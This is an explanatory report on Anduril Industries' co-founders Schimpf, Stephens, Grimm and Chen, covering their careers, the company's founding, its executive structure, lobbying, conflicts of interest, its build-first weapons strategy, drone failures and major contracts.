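# The leadership of Anduril Industries: Brian Schimpf, Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen

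## Who are the four, and how did they come to found Anduril?

Anduril Industries is an American defense company based in Costa Mesa, California. It makes drones, missiles, an autonomous submarine, surveillance towers and systems for shooting down hostile drones. Its software platform, Lattice, connects these products, merging data from many sensors into one picture and passing orders to drones, sensors and weapons. The company's first backer was Founders Fund, investor Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Three of its five founders came from Palantir, a data analysis company co-founded by Thiel that supplies US intelligence and the military. Anduril set out to compete with the primes, the large established contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and RTX, that sell weapons directly to the Pentagon. It is still much smaller than they are. *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) put its 2025 revenue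 at $2.2 billion.

Anduril's best-known founder is Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual reality headset. The other four are Brian Schimpf, chief executive since the start; Trae Stephens, now executive chairman; Matt Grimm, the chief operating officer; and Joe Chen, who makes the fewest public appearances. Two of these four had built an autonomous vehicle together as students.

### Four careers

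Schimpf and Grimm were both in Cornell University's class of 2006 and worked on its entry in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles with a $2 million prize in 2005. Congress had told the Pentagon to make a third of its ground vehicles autonomous by 2015, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the race to find people who could do it. In March 2005, Schimpf led the team's computer science group and Grimm led its business group, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Robotics Team Drives for the Gold* (2005).

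Schimpf explained the software to the student newspaper at the time. The vehicle carried a laser scanner, radar and two cameras. One program filtered noise from their readings and combined the rest into a single model of the surroundings. The steering software, which the students called the A.I., then had to find a path through that model. One candidate was an algorithm called D*, which divides the world into cells, gives each cell a penalty and follows the path with the lowest total. D* sometimes produced paths that no real vehicle could follow, so the students were adapting it.

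The car, a military buggy they called Titan, was one of 23 finalists from nearly 200 entrants. It drove well for nine miles of the 131.6-mile course, then hit a bridge guardrail. According to the team's explanation in the Cornell Daily Sun's *C.U. Competes in DARPA Challenge* (2005), Titan's GPS unit switched modes as the car reached the bridge, and its height reading jumped by six feet. The software registered a wall that was not there, and the car swerved. A DARPA chase vehicle overrode the system to stop it. One team member thought DARPA had acted too hastily and that Titan would have corrected itself. DARPA eliminated the car. Stanford won, and four other teams finished.

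The next contest, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, went better. The vehicles had to drive through a mock town, obeying traffic law among other moving cars. DARPA was offering Cornell up to $1 million, and the team had shrunk from about 40 people to 13. The Cornell Daily Sun's *C.U. Finalist for DARPA* (2006) reported that Schimpf led the artificial intelligence group and another graduate, Pete Moran, was project manager. The new car, a Chevrolet Tahoe named Skynet, was one of six finishers among 11 finalists, according to Virginia Tech (2007), whose team took third. Cornell finished outside the top three and had a low-speed collision with MIT's car during the race.

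Milken Institute's *Brian Schimpf* calls him "Founder and Lead" of Cornell's autonomous vehicle program, but "Lead" fits the software better than the whole program. The newspaper's reports from the time show him as one of several group leaders, and the technical papers are consistent with that. He was one of several authors on the paper about the first car, *Cornell University's 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge Entry* (2007), and is eighth of thirteen on the paper about the second, *Team Cornell's Skynet*, by Miller, Campbell and colleagues. He may well have founded the program with Grimm, since The Org's *Matthew Grimm* describes Grimm as co-founding the entries with him.

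According to Garfinkle, Schimpf joined Palantir right out of Cornell, stayed for about a decade, and left as director of engineering. The Milken Institute credits him with building Foundry, one of Palantir's main products, though he led teams there rather than working alone. He still cannot discuss some of what those teams made. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Garfinkle that Schimpf had a gift for spotting the sound idea in a messy, bad-tempered argument and turning it into a plan that a team could carry out.

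Grimm left Cornell with a bachelor's degree in mechanical and aerospace engineering and a master's in systems engineering. He advised the Pentagon as a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, then became an early hire at Palantir, which sent him to Iraq and Afghanistan to see that US forces had technology that worked for them. After that he spent some time in venture capital in the San Francisco Bay Area. This comes from The Org, whose text reads like a company biography, but LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, a listing of Anduril's people and investors, has the same sequence of Booz Allen and then Palantir. (The same listing makes Schimpf a "former DARPA researcher". That looks like a garbled memory of the races, since his biographies have him competing in DARPA's contests and never working for the agency.)

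Stephens is the only one of the four without an engineering background. He grew up in Lebanon, Ohio, and was in his last year of high school on September 11, 2001. The attacks turned him toward national security, as they did Grimm. He studied Arabic and security at Georgetown University, graduating in 2005. He then worked in computational linguistics at a US intelligence agency that he does not name, particularly on software for matching Arabic and Persian names across databases. The job disappointed him because, by his own estimate, he spent a full day of every week running searches and merging files. In 2008 he joined Palantir, where he led teams that sold to defense and intelligence customers and helped design the analysis software. Around the end of 2013 he moved to Founders Fund as an investor.

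Published accounts get Chen's career wrong most often, and some list him as a former Palantir colleague of Schimpf, Stephens and Grimm. The Org's *Joseph Chen* doesn't mention Palantir. Chen studied electrical engineering at Rice University and took an MBA at the University of Southern California. He was one of the first employees of Oculus VR, Luckey's headset company. He worked on hardware there as product lead and also dealt with outside developers who were making things other than games. He later left to produce virtual reality content with new kinds of camera. After ten years in engineering and product development, he enlisted in the Army National Guard as a paratrooper. Harrison and Maini (2026), in *Anduril Industries*, also describe him as an Oculus engineer, and say he is the only one of the five founders to have served in the armed forces. The founding team was therefore three people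 from Palantir and two from Oculus.

### The founding

Stephens and Luckey met in June 2014 at a Founders Fund retreat on Sonora Island in British Columbia. Luckey had just sold Oculus to Facebook for more than $2 billion. Stephens was about six months into a job looking for the next Palantir or SpaceX, a young company that could win serious business from the government. Both were interested in defense technology, and they began to imagine starting a company together. They didn't start one then because Luckey was still working for Facebook.

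Harrison and Maini write that Stephens searched for two years and found no defense startup worth backing. He concluded that a small company with one clever military application would not be enough, and that the country needed an entirely new prime contractor, able to compete with Lockheed Martin and Raytheon (now RTX) in every area. Nobody seemed to be building one, so he and Luckey would have to. The story is tidy, and Harrison and Maini are not neutral. They write for the research arm of a venture capital firm, have produced a book about Anduril, and think it may be the most important of the roughly 500 companies the firm has covered. Other accounts trace the idea partly to conversations between Stephens and colleagues at Palantir, which would make Luckey less central to it.

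Luckey then lost his job at Facebook, almost certainly in 2017. Harrison and Maini say the company fired him, "allegedly" over a small donation to a pro-Trump group. Garfinkle says outright that he was fired for supporting Trump. Luckey says the same, but Facebook denies it. Harrison and Maini date the firing to 2016, but Garfinkle puts it in 2017, other accounts have Luckey leaving in March of that year, and Anduril was a legal entity by April 20. Harrison and Maini also say the founders were recruiting staff a week after he left, which would be odd if the company then took many months to form. Their 2016 date may have come from the donation, which belongs to that year's presidential campaign.

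The day after Facebook let Luckey go, he contacted Stephens, who had spent part of the winter on Trump's Pentagon transition team. Stephens brought in Grimm, whom he considered "the best person I know at starting a company", and Luckey brought in Chen. According to Harrison and Maini, a week after Luckey's departure the four invited about half a dozen possible recruits to his house, served them lunch from Chick-fil-A, and pitched a real-life Stark Industries, the weapons company in the *Iron Man* comics and films. Everyone who came to the lunch, including Schimpf, ended up joining.

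In another version, Luckey, Stephens and Grimm pitched to directors at Palantir, and Schimpf was the one who decided to join. Both versions could describe the same event. Schimpf, Stephens and Grimm were already old friends, and Schimpf had first talked to Luckey years earlier at a Founders Fund event.

Persuading Schimpf to run the company took more work. He had spent his whole career at Palantir, its success had made his reputation, and he was one of its senior engineering leaders. According to Garfinkle, every founder except Schimpf insists that he was the obvious choice from early on. "There were no other candidates," Luckey told her. Stephens argued that a company that needs to hire brilliant engineers should have one in charge, "because engineers want to work for brilliant engineers". Grimm told Schimpf that he, Luckey and Stephens had each agreed to defer to him, and finished by saying,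 "This is your company." That was the decisive appeal, or at least the one the founders remember.

The founders were recalling this nine years later, for a flattering magazine profile, and people tend to remember a choice that worked as having been obvious. Still, the offer to Schimpf is striking, because either Luckey or Stephens could have claimed the top job. Luckey had fame and a fortune from Oculus, and Stephens had the connection to Founders Fund, which put up the first money. Schimpf has held the job ever since. He told Garfinkle he said yes because the Pentagon had always struggled to connect its data and build new applications on it, and he had begun to see what a system for doing that should look like.

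### The first tower

Anduril's first product was the Sentry, an unarmed, solar-powered surveillance tower that detects people and vehicles by itself. In June 2017 the company's executives proposed it to the California office of the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for the border, as a cheap way to watch the border. Officials would see a working version in late September, so the engineers had three or four months to build one.

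The company was tiny. Grimm recalls in Sourcery's *Full Anduril R&D Tour* that its early premises were a former lost-luggage garage of about 5,000 square feet, with mold and no bathroom. Schimpf spent months in the desert at Apple Valley, California, writing code and assembling the system with a handful of engineers. In Garfinkle's *Brian Schimpf has been quietly running Anduril since its earliest days* (2026), a companion piece to her profile, he describes the mobile office trailer they worked from, the abandoned boats in the sand, and a man who turned up with a backhoe, moved some dirt around and left. The nearest sandwich shop was a 45-minute round trip.

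On the morning of the demonstration, Schimpf was pacing with his eyes closed, stroking his beard. Stephens, the investor, and Grimm, the operations man, asked what he needed from them. He said he needed silence for a while, and they left him to it. This is Stephens's account, but the deference Grimm had promised seems to have been real at least that day, with both men following the engineer's lead.

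The demonstration went well, according to Garfinkle, though she gives no measurements from the day, and the towers became Anduril's first sale. Quartz, drawing on Steven Levy's reporting for *Wired*, gave figures for the border pilots that followed. Near San Diego, the system led to ten interceptions in its first 12 days, and in Texas, a ten-week test led to 55 arrests. These figures show that the towers could find people and that agents could act on what they found. They are much less useful for judging how good the towers were, because they leave out the people the sensors missed and the times agents drove out and found no one.

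The hardware was not new either. Quartz described cameras and sensors on 30-foot poles, two miles apart, that Anduril had assembled from consumer technology. *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021), an article on the long search for a "smart wall" at the border, calls the Sentry "essentially, a camera on a pole" and notes that several surveillance towers had come before it. Anduril mostly added software. Its engineers trained a program on publicly available data to tell a person from a tumbleweed, so that nobody had to watch the screens all day.

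That software grew into Lattice. Luckey has said the idea came from thinking about Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and can therefore predict the future, and wondering how close a machine could come. Harrison and Maini repeat this account from a 2024 magazine profile. Schimpf put it more plainly in 2026, saying he had been working on the problem "for the better part of 20 years". That dates his work to before Palantir, to about the time he was at Cornell, trying to combine readings from a laser, a radar and two cameras into one model that a car could steer by.

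## Who runs what, and how have the roles changed since 2017?

The other founders seem to have kept their promise to defer to Schimpf. He is still chief executive, and all five founders remained at the company in April 2026, according to Harrison and Maini. Most of the changes since 2017 have been one level down, where Anduril has added two presidents, a finance chief and a growing number of senior vice presidents.

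### The founders

Schimpf is responsible for strategy, products and engineering, though he now delegates much of each. Gokul Subramanian, who followed him from Palantir, is senior vice president of engineering. Schimpf is also responsible for the business. In February 2026 Garfinkle watched him take questions from staff at the Washington office, where an engineer asked about the risk of relying on a few customers. Schimpf said the business was "outrageously concentrated" and immediately turned to how the company should deal with that, which included taking small deals and hoping they grow.

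Grimm is chief operating officer, but it is unclear exactly what he oversees because other executives run much of what the title would normally include. Matthew Steckman, one of the two presidents, oversees corporate operations. Keith Flynn, a former director of manufacturing at Tesla, joined as senior vice president of production to build out Arsenal-1, the company's weapons factory in Ohio. Flynn may well report to Grimm, but the published charts don't make this clear. A partly outdated chart on The Org places Grimm and both presidents at the same level under Schimpf.

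Stephens, the executive chairman, chairs the board and deals with investors while remaining a partner at Founders Fund. Unlike an ordinary chairman, an executive chairman also helps run the company, but how much time Stephens spends on Anduril is not public. GlobalData, a business information service, still listed him only as chairman in July 2026, but it was probably using the title loosely, since other listings and news reports from 2025 and 2026 call him executive chairman.

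Luckey has no operating title. Lightspeed's *Anduril*, a page from one of the company's investors, lists him just as "Founder". His main job is to argue for the company in public, and in the autumn of 2026 he began doing something similar inside the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons and battlefields led by Luckey, Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich. Days earlier, Luckey had told an interviewer that the country should design missiles that car factories can make, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*. Anduril already designs its products for mass production from commercial parts. Hegseth said the project would not write new strategies or policies, but it is supposed to identify the capabilities the military needs, some of which Anduril sells.

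Published accounts of Anduril don't describe what Chen has built, managed or decided there since 2017, though his years at Oculus make hardware the obvious guess. Lightspeed lists him only as "Co-Founder". The Org lists him with Stephens under "Board & advisors", outside the reporting lines, but this doesn't establish that he has a seat on the board.

### The executives below them

| Executive | Joined | Earlier post at Anduril | Latest known post |
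|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Brose | November 2018 | Chief strategy officer | President and chief strategy officer, from January 2025 |
| Matthew Steckman | May 2018 | Chief revenue officer | President and chief business officer, from January 2025 |
| Babak Siavoshy | May 2018 | Chief legal officer | Chief financial officer, from January 2023 |
| Matthew Kaplan | 2020 | Senior vice president of corporate operations, from January 2025 | Chief administrative officer |
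| David Goodrich | February 2022 | None known | Executive chairman and chief executive for Australia and Asia Pacific |

Brose came from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon and drafts the Senate's version of the yearly defense policy bill. He ran its staff for four years and before that advised Senator John McCain. Anduril made him and Steckman presidents on January 23, 2025, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anduril promotes key leaders*. Seven weeks earlier, Brose was still chief strategy officer, the title on his testimony to a House committee, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024).

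The company's own announcement, which OrangeSlices AI reprinted as *Anduril announces key promotions*, lists each president's duties. Brose leads corporate strategy, business development, government relations, communications and international business. Steckman oversees corporate and executive operations, the divisions, business performance and revenue. Brose's duties are mostly external and Steckman's mostly internal, although it isn't obvious where Brose's business development stops and Steckman's revenue starts. Brose's duties also cover much of what strategy means at a defense company, so Schimpf must share that job in practice. Brose also speaks for the company on strategy, and in Stassis's *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (2026), he argues for cheaper weapons that factories can produce in quantity.

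Harrison and Maini write that Steckman joined as president and chief business officer in 2018. That can't be right, since the 2025 announcement presents the title as a promotion. An old list of executives on MicroVentures, an investment platform, gives his title as chief revenue officer, a title he had also held at Zipline, a drone delivery company. Before Zipline, he worked at Palantir.

Siavoshy is a lawyer who became finance chief, but his work already extended beyond law. His biography for an event held by the investment firm StepStone Group says he ran contracts, pricing and compliance as well as legal work, and founded the team that buys other companies. The same MicroVentures list names Michael Galvin as finance chief while Siavoshy was still in the legal post. Orange County Business Journal's *Babak Siavoshy* lists him as chief legal officer in December 2022, just after a fundraising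 that valued Anduril at about $8 billion, which is consistent with a move the following month. He still appears to hold the finance post, since GlobalData listed him in it in July 2026 and no successor has surfaced. Such listings can be years out of date, however, and The Org still calls him general counsel.

Matthew Kaplan joined Anduril as director of revenue operations and is now chief administrative officer. His rise is the clearest sign of how much administration the company now needs. According to GovConWire's *Matthew Kaplan Promoted to Anduril Chief Administrative Officer*, he now oversees staffing, security, revenue operations and integrating the companies that Anduril buys.

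The known changes in the second half of 2026 did not involve the founders, the two presidents or the finance chief. In September, Globes' *Anduril to appoint Amiram Norkin to head Israel activity* (2026) reported that Norkin, a former commander of the Israeli Air Force, would lead the company's entry into Israel. In October, Antoine McCord returned to Anduril after a year and a half as chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security (Wilkinson, *Former DHS CIO lands back at Anduril*, 2026).

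### Dividing up Washington

Schimpf and Luckey handle most of the company's contact with politicians. Garfinkle describes a rough division by party, with Schimpf taking the Democrats and Luckey the Republicans. Schimpf calls himself a "minority-opinion Democrat". He told Garfinkle that he is pro-growth and somewhat pro-institution, and that he thinks society should take some care of people who can't care for themselves. Luckey, a longtime Trump supporter, says Schimpf raised money for Joe Biden.

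The arrangement gives Anduril someone sympathetic to send to either party. This is hard to check because federal lobbying reports have to name only those employees who spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying, and few chief executives do. Anduril's report to the U.S. Senate (2026) for April to June lists six in-house lobbyists, none of them a founder, and spending of $460,000. At that rate, Anduril would spend about $1.8 million a year, the same as Harrison and Maini's figure for 2024, although revenue has more than doubled since then. The subjects include border towers, rocket motors, drones and export controls, and the offices lobbied include the Pentagon and the National Security Council.

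According to Harrison and Maini, Anduril hired lobbyists in its first week and was meeting officials and members of Congress within five days. Several founders had learned at Palantir that a better product might not be enough, because Palantir had spent years failing to sell to the government and finally sued it. Schimpf says a company in this business has to build the technology and also help work out the policy changes it needs. Luckey describes policy as "legal enforcement of meritocracy", meaning rules that make the government buy whatever works best.

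A rule can favor merit and a particular seller at the same time, which is a problem for Luckey's phrase. Trump's tax and spending law of July 2025 pays for border surveillance towers only if the border agency has tested and accepted them as autonomous. The agency already used Anduril's Sentry towers, and The Intercept, an investigative news site, called the law a "gift to Anduril". Anduril's lobbyists list the law among the subjects they lobby on. That doesn't show they wrote the condition, and there are honest reasons to want towers that don't need someone watching a screen.

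The company also hires people from the government's buying side. Gregory Kausner, its senior vice president for global defense since 2022, had performed the duties of the Pentagon's top acquisition official, according to his biography for the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024). FedScoop's *Anduril appoints Goldfein, MacFarland to advisory board* lists a former Air Force chief of staff, a former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition and a former acting secretary of homeland security among its outside advisers. McCord has now moved in both directions between government and industry, and the department where he ran technology was Anduril's first customer. The practice reflects the industry more than these founders, since the primes have hired this way for decades, but Anduril has adopted it quickly for a company that presents itself as an outsider.

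### Stephens's overlapping positions

Stephens has advised the government on defense, invested in defense companies and chaired one, and some of these roles have overlapped.

Biographies credit Stephens with leading the Pentagon side of Trump's transition in late 2016. That may overstate his role, since he was a 33-year-old venture capitalist on a team that included former defense officials. Anduril did not yet exist, so he could not have favored it, but he and Luckey had already talked about starting a defense company.

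His next government role did overlap with Anduril. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, published a study of software buying called *Software Is Never Done*. Stephens was one of its authors. Biographies also say he served on the board, though they may be confusing it with the group that wrote the study. *Software Is Never Done* urged the Pentagon to buy and update software continuously instead of treating it like a ship or a tank, which is finished once. Many people with no financial interest in the reform agreed, but Stephens was chairman of a company whose main product was military software and which would benefit from it. He later sat on an Atlantic Council commission on "software-defined warfare", which reported in March 2025.

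In November 2024, Trump's team approached Stephens again, which Fortune (2024) took as a sign of Thiel's continuing influence. Press reports that month named him as a possible deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking post. Such reports can rest on as little as one phone call, so they are decent evidence that the team contacted him but poor evidence that it offered him the job. The post went to Stephen Feinberg, another investor. A nomination would have required Stephens to publish his finances and make an agreement about his Anduril shares, but he stayed in business and did neither.

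Stephens has also kept founding companies. Varda Space Industries, which he co-founded in 2020, makes materials in orbit and returns them to Earth. Valinor, which he co-founded in 2024, develops products for government customers, including a mobile field hospital and a charging station for drones. Founders Fund helped start both. Valinor belongs to Anduril's partner program for Lattice, so Stephens, as Anduril's chairman, has ties to both companies in that arrangement.

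The largest sums are in Anduril's own fundraising, where Stephens has an interest on both sides. The investor wants a low price per share, and the existing shareholders want a high one. Founders Fund has invested in every round, and its share of the 2026 round, about $624 million, would take its total to at least $2.6 billion, according to The Information. Ithildin's *Founders Fund*, an anonymous online dossier, cites an April 2025 securities filing that names Stephens, Thiel and Napoleon Ta as managing members of a $4.6 billion Founders Fund vehicle. If that is right, Stephens was helping to run a large pool of the firm's money two months before it made its biggest investment ever, in the company he chairs.

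That investment was $1 billion of the $2.5 billion round of June 2025, which Founders Fund led. The lead investor normally negotiates the price. Private Equity Wire's *Founders Fund leads $2.5bn Anduril funding round as valuation doubles to $30.5bn* reports that Stephens told Bloomberg Television that investors had wanted more shares than were on offer. He meant this as good news, but heavy demand can also mean that shares are underpriced. However, the price was more than double that of the previous round, which suggests that he was not getting his firm a bargain at Anduril's expense. A high price also benefits Founders Fund by raising the stated value of the shares it already owns.

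In other rounds, outsiders had more influence on the price. In 2024 Founders Fund shared the lead with Sands Capital and had its own law firm (Cooley, *Founders Fund Co-Leads Anduril’s $1.5 Billion Series F*, 2024), and in 2026 Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital led. These are real protections, but the problem is likely to recur, because by July 2026 Anduril was in talks about another round (Jeans and Wang, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, 2026).

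His public commentary raises a smaller version of it. In June 2026 he told Lazarus, for *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout* (2026), that most mid-stage defense startups are wildly overpriced and that their founders have too much ego to sell for less. He expected one or two newcomers to become serious competitors and dismissed the others as "noise". Few people know the market better, and he may be right, but Anduril buys defense startups and would pay less for them if other investors agreed with him.

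The best reply to these concerns is that the positions are public. Founders Fund and Anduril both advertise the connection, and every investor who joins a round knows about it. Stephens's firm also makes money only if Anduril's shares rise, so he has a strong reason to want the company run well. This answers investors' concerns better than those of taxpayers, who have no say in the matter and for whom a high share price might mean expensive contracts.

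There is no public record of Stephens recusing himself from Anduril's side of a funding round or from any part of his government work. He may have done so many times without it becoming public, since most transition team members are not government employees, members of federal advisory boards generally file their financial disclosures confidentially, and private companies don't have to publish their directors' votes.

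### Shares and votes

For the same reason, outsiders can't say who could overrule Schimpf. His co-founders' promise gives him no legal right to the job. In a company like this, shareholders elect the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Anduril does not publish how many shares each founder holds, whether some shares carry extra votes, or what rights Founders Fund received for its $2.6 billion. Luckey could have more votes than Schimpf, or Founders Fund more than either. If Anduril lists on the stock market, it will have to disclose the large shareholdings, the voting rights and its dealings with firms connected to its directors.

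## What strategy do they argue for, and has it worked?

Anduril's founders want to develop weapons with the company's own money, before the Pentagon orders them, and sell them as finished products. They also want to deliver early, improve the product afterward, and design everything for mass production. So far this approach has brought in big contracts and a sharp rise in sales. It has also produced at least one drone that disappointed in war, and losses of around $1 billion a year, which investors are covering.

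### The case for building first

Schimpf told Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in Anduril, that the founders based their plan on the expectation that cheap autonomous systems and large numbers of sensors would dominate the next 20 or 30 years. In an interview with Lux Capital, another venture firm, he said the defense industry had missed this shift, which left room for a new prime contractor.

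The primes do much of their development under cost-plus contracts, in which the government repays what the contractor spends and adds a fee. Sacra's *Anduril Productizes Defense Systems*, a page from a company that sells research on private firms, puts the usual fee at 7 to 9 percent. At 8 percent, a contractor earns $8 million on a project estimated at $100 million and $16 million on one estimated at $200 million. Under federal law, the fee doesn't grow automatically when a project goes over its estimate, but the government still pays the extra cost. A contractor therefore has little reason to propose something cheap or to finish it quickly.

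Anduril pays for development itself and then charges a fixed price, so it bears any cost overruns and keeps the extra profit if a product turns out to be cheap to make. Garfinkle describes the company's pitch as delivering in two years what would take a prime contractor five. The older system, in which the government repays a contractor's costs, also has advantages. Few companies would design a nuclear submarine without a committed buyer. Repaying costs also lets the government see them, whereas it may not know how much of a fixed price is profit.

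Schimpf says he asks customers whether they want a product as it is or would rather wait another year, and that they almost always take it now. He would rather sell something imperfect than spend a decade and billions of dollars perfecting it. He applies the same thinking to the company. His head of engineering says he likes to run it "two clicks more chaotic and disorganized" than anyone sane would.

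The argument for mass production became much easier to make in 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran. Schimpf told Garfinkle that US forces had used up about 30 percent of their Tomahawk cruise missiles, firing "a decade of production in about three days". *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the ‘new normal’* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he told a conference in June that they had fired about 850 Tomahawks in four weeks, and that replacements were being made at about 90 a year. That is nine and a half years of production, which roughly matches his "decade" but contradicts his "three days". Stephens, interviewed for Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, put production at a few hundred a year, which would mean the military had fired a few years' worth. Using up missiles at any of these rates would be alarming in a war with China.

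Stephens also complains that Patriot interceptors, which he prices at $3 million each, have been shooting down $60,000 drones. He would keep the expensive missiles for difficult targets and use cheaper ones for the rest. The United States makes about 685 Patriots a year, and Kuwait, Qatar and other Gulf buyers have to wait while it refills its own stocks. Stephens thinks some may turn to China instead. His argument is plausible, but it is also a sales pitch, since Anduril makes cheap missiles and wants to sell them to the same governments.

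Schimpf worries more about materials. He says China has systematically bought up suppliers of critical minerals, rare earth magnets and copper film, and that Anduril is looking for ways to secure germanium years in advance. He also thinks the United States can hardly hurt China's economy without catastrophic damage to its own. Stephens calls trade "the only real lever we have against China". The two views are compatible, but together they suggest that the United States can make little use of trade as leverage against China.

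Keith Flynn, who runs production, told the National Association of Manufacturers in *How Anduril Is Transforming Defense Technology* that, to make weapons cheaply, Anduril uses off-the-shelf components and borrows methods from the car industry. Schimpf told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that labor is often a small part of a product's cost and that robotic assembly lines don't yet make sense, so most of the savings must come from simpler designs and cheaper parts. Grimm appears in Sourcery's *Inside Anduril. Exclusive HQ Tour w/ Founding Team*, but Stephens, Flynn and Brose have made most of the public case for the factories.

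### Altius in Ukraine

The strategy's clearest combat test is Altius, a winged drone that can conduct surveillance or carry a warhead. Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023, according to two sources quoted in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Garfinkle summarizes reports that the drones crashed, missed their targets and struggled against Russian jamming, and that Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Anduril says Ukraine still uses them. Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", a figure nobody outside the company has confirmed.

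Anduril has some outside support. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to send more Altius drones for use around the Black Sea. The British defense ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had received them and was satisfied. Both accounts may be true, since army units could have given up on the first batch while the navy found a use for a later one, but Ukraine's armed forces won't discuss it.

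Schimpf concedes that Altius didn't suit Ukraine. He told Garfinkle that Anduril had designed it for launch from aircraft because US forces usually fight far from their bases, whereas Ukraine needed something cheap that it could launch from the ground and make in huge numbers. If the war were starting a year from now, he said, Anduril would first send Barracuda, its low-cost cruise missile. His explanation accounts for a drone that was too expensive or awkward to launch, but does much less to explain one that crashed or lost its way under jamming. It also fits poorly with Anduril's description of Altius as a drone that can launch from ground, air or sea.

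Anduril's Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, had similar trouble. The company sent about 40 early in the war, and the first model coped badly with jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the loss of satellite navigation would affect flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the time, and that an updated model delivered in December 2023 fixed them. The war does support the founders' wider argument about cheap drones, although other companies benefited. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said Ukrainian firms had made 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024.

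### The failed tests

In late November 2025, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal published investigations of Anduril about a day apart. Reuters obtained an Air Force summary of tests that month at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where one Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and another spiraled down soon afterward. Reuters also verified a video of an updated Ghost drone spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers at an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed the Ghost crash on a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesman said the model had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold.

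The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) covered other products, and the Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarizes its findings. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice stopped automatically after failing to follow their instructions. In August, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of a Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, before a planned flight test. The same month, an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

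The Journal took its headline from Anduril's reply, an essay titled "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built", according to the newsletter Defense Tech Signals. The company called the failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and said the stories were "clearly sourced" from competitors. Schimpf told Albergotti that the incumbents were right, from their own point of view, to try to knock Anduril down, and that "they're gonna fight dirty". Competitors may well have encouraged the coverage, but the test summary came from the Air Force. Reuters also interviewed more than a dozen people, including former employees, military officials and people working with drones in Ukraine.

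The more convincing part of the reply is that test failures are normal. A company that pays for its own tests can accept some crashes, and if it never crashes a drone, it is probably learning too slowly. But outsiders would need a failure rate to judge whether Anduril fails too often. Anduril told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't provide the results. The defense also doesn't apply to Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones. Delivering early and improving later means that customers do some of the testing, which is reasonable for an Army unit on exercise but much less so for a unit under fire.

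Schimpf also points out that the F-35 fighter and the newest aircraft carriers have had long delays and technical failures of their own, but Anduril was founded to improve on those programs.

The reports don't seem to have put off the Pentagon. On the day of the Eglin crashes, it announced an order for more Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. But Albergotti repeats a report that earlier in 2025 Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, wondered aloud whether Anduril was "a real company" or only made "toys". That account comes from a single unnamed person who heard him.

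### The contracts

In March 2026 the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over ten years. News reports often drop the "up to", but the figure is a ceiling on what the Army may order, not a sum it has promised to spend. In October Anduril announced a smaller Army contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, for battlefield command technology. The Army initially funded only $162.8 million of it, or 9 percent, according to 商傳媒's *美軍事科技新創安杜里爾估值飆升 潛力 IPO 引市場矚目* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

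The Air Force's choice of Fury is stronger evidence that Anduril can compete with the primes. Fury is a drone wingman, meant to fly ahead of a piloted fighter and find and shoot at enemies before the pilot comes within their range. In April 2024, the Air Force picked Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to develop competing designs. Anduril won a contract for the program in mid-2026, weeks before *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters* (Novelly, 2026) reported on its next aircraft.

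Fury also supports the claim about speed. *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman, 2025) gives the company's count of 556 days from the start of development to the first flight, which is very fast for a jet. But that count starts in April 2024, the month the Air Force chose Anduril, so it began with a government contract. The design was begun by Blue Force Technologies, which Anduril bought in 2023. Fury is therefore a weaker example of building something before a customer asks for it.

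### The factories

Arsenal-1 delivered its first Fury on July 27, 2026, meeting Stephens's promise of Furys from Ohio that summer. *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026) notes that JobsOhio, the state's development corporation, had given Anduril a $310 million grant. Anduril looks further from meeting an earlier target. In September 2024, Stephens told Mathews (2024), in *Defense tech startup Anduril has hired more than 1,000 employees*, that the company had to "be ready to build hundreds in a couple of years", though he added that the timing was up to the Pentagon.

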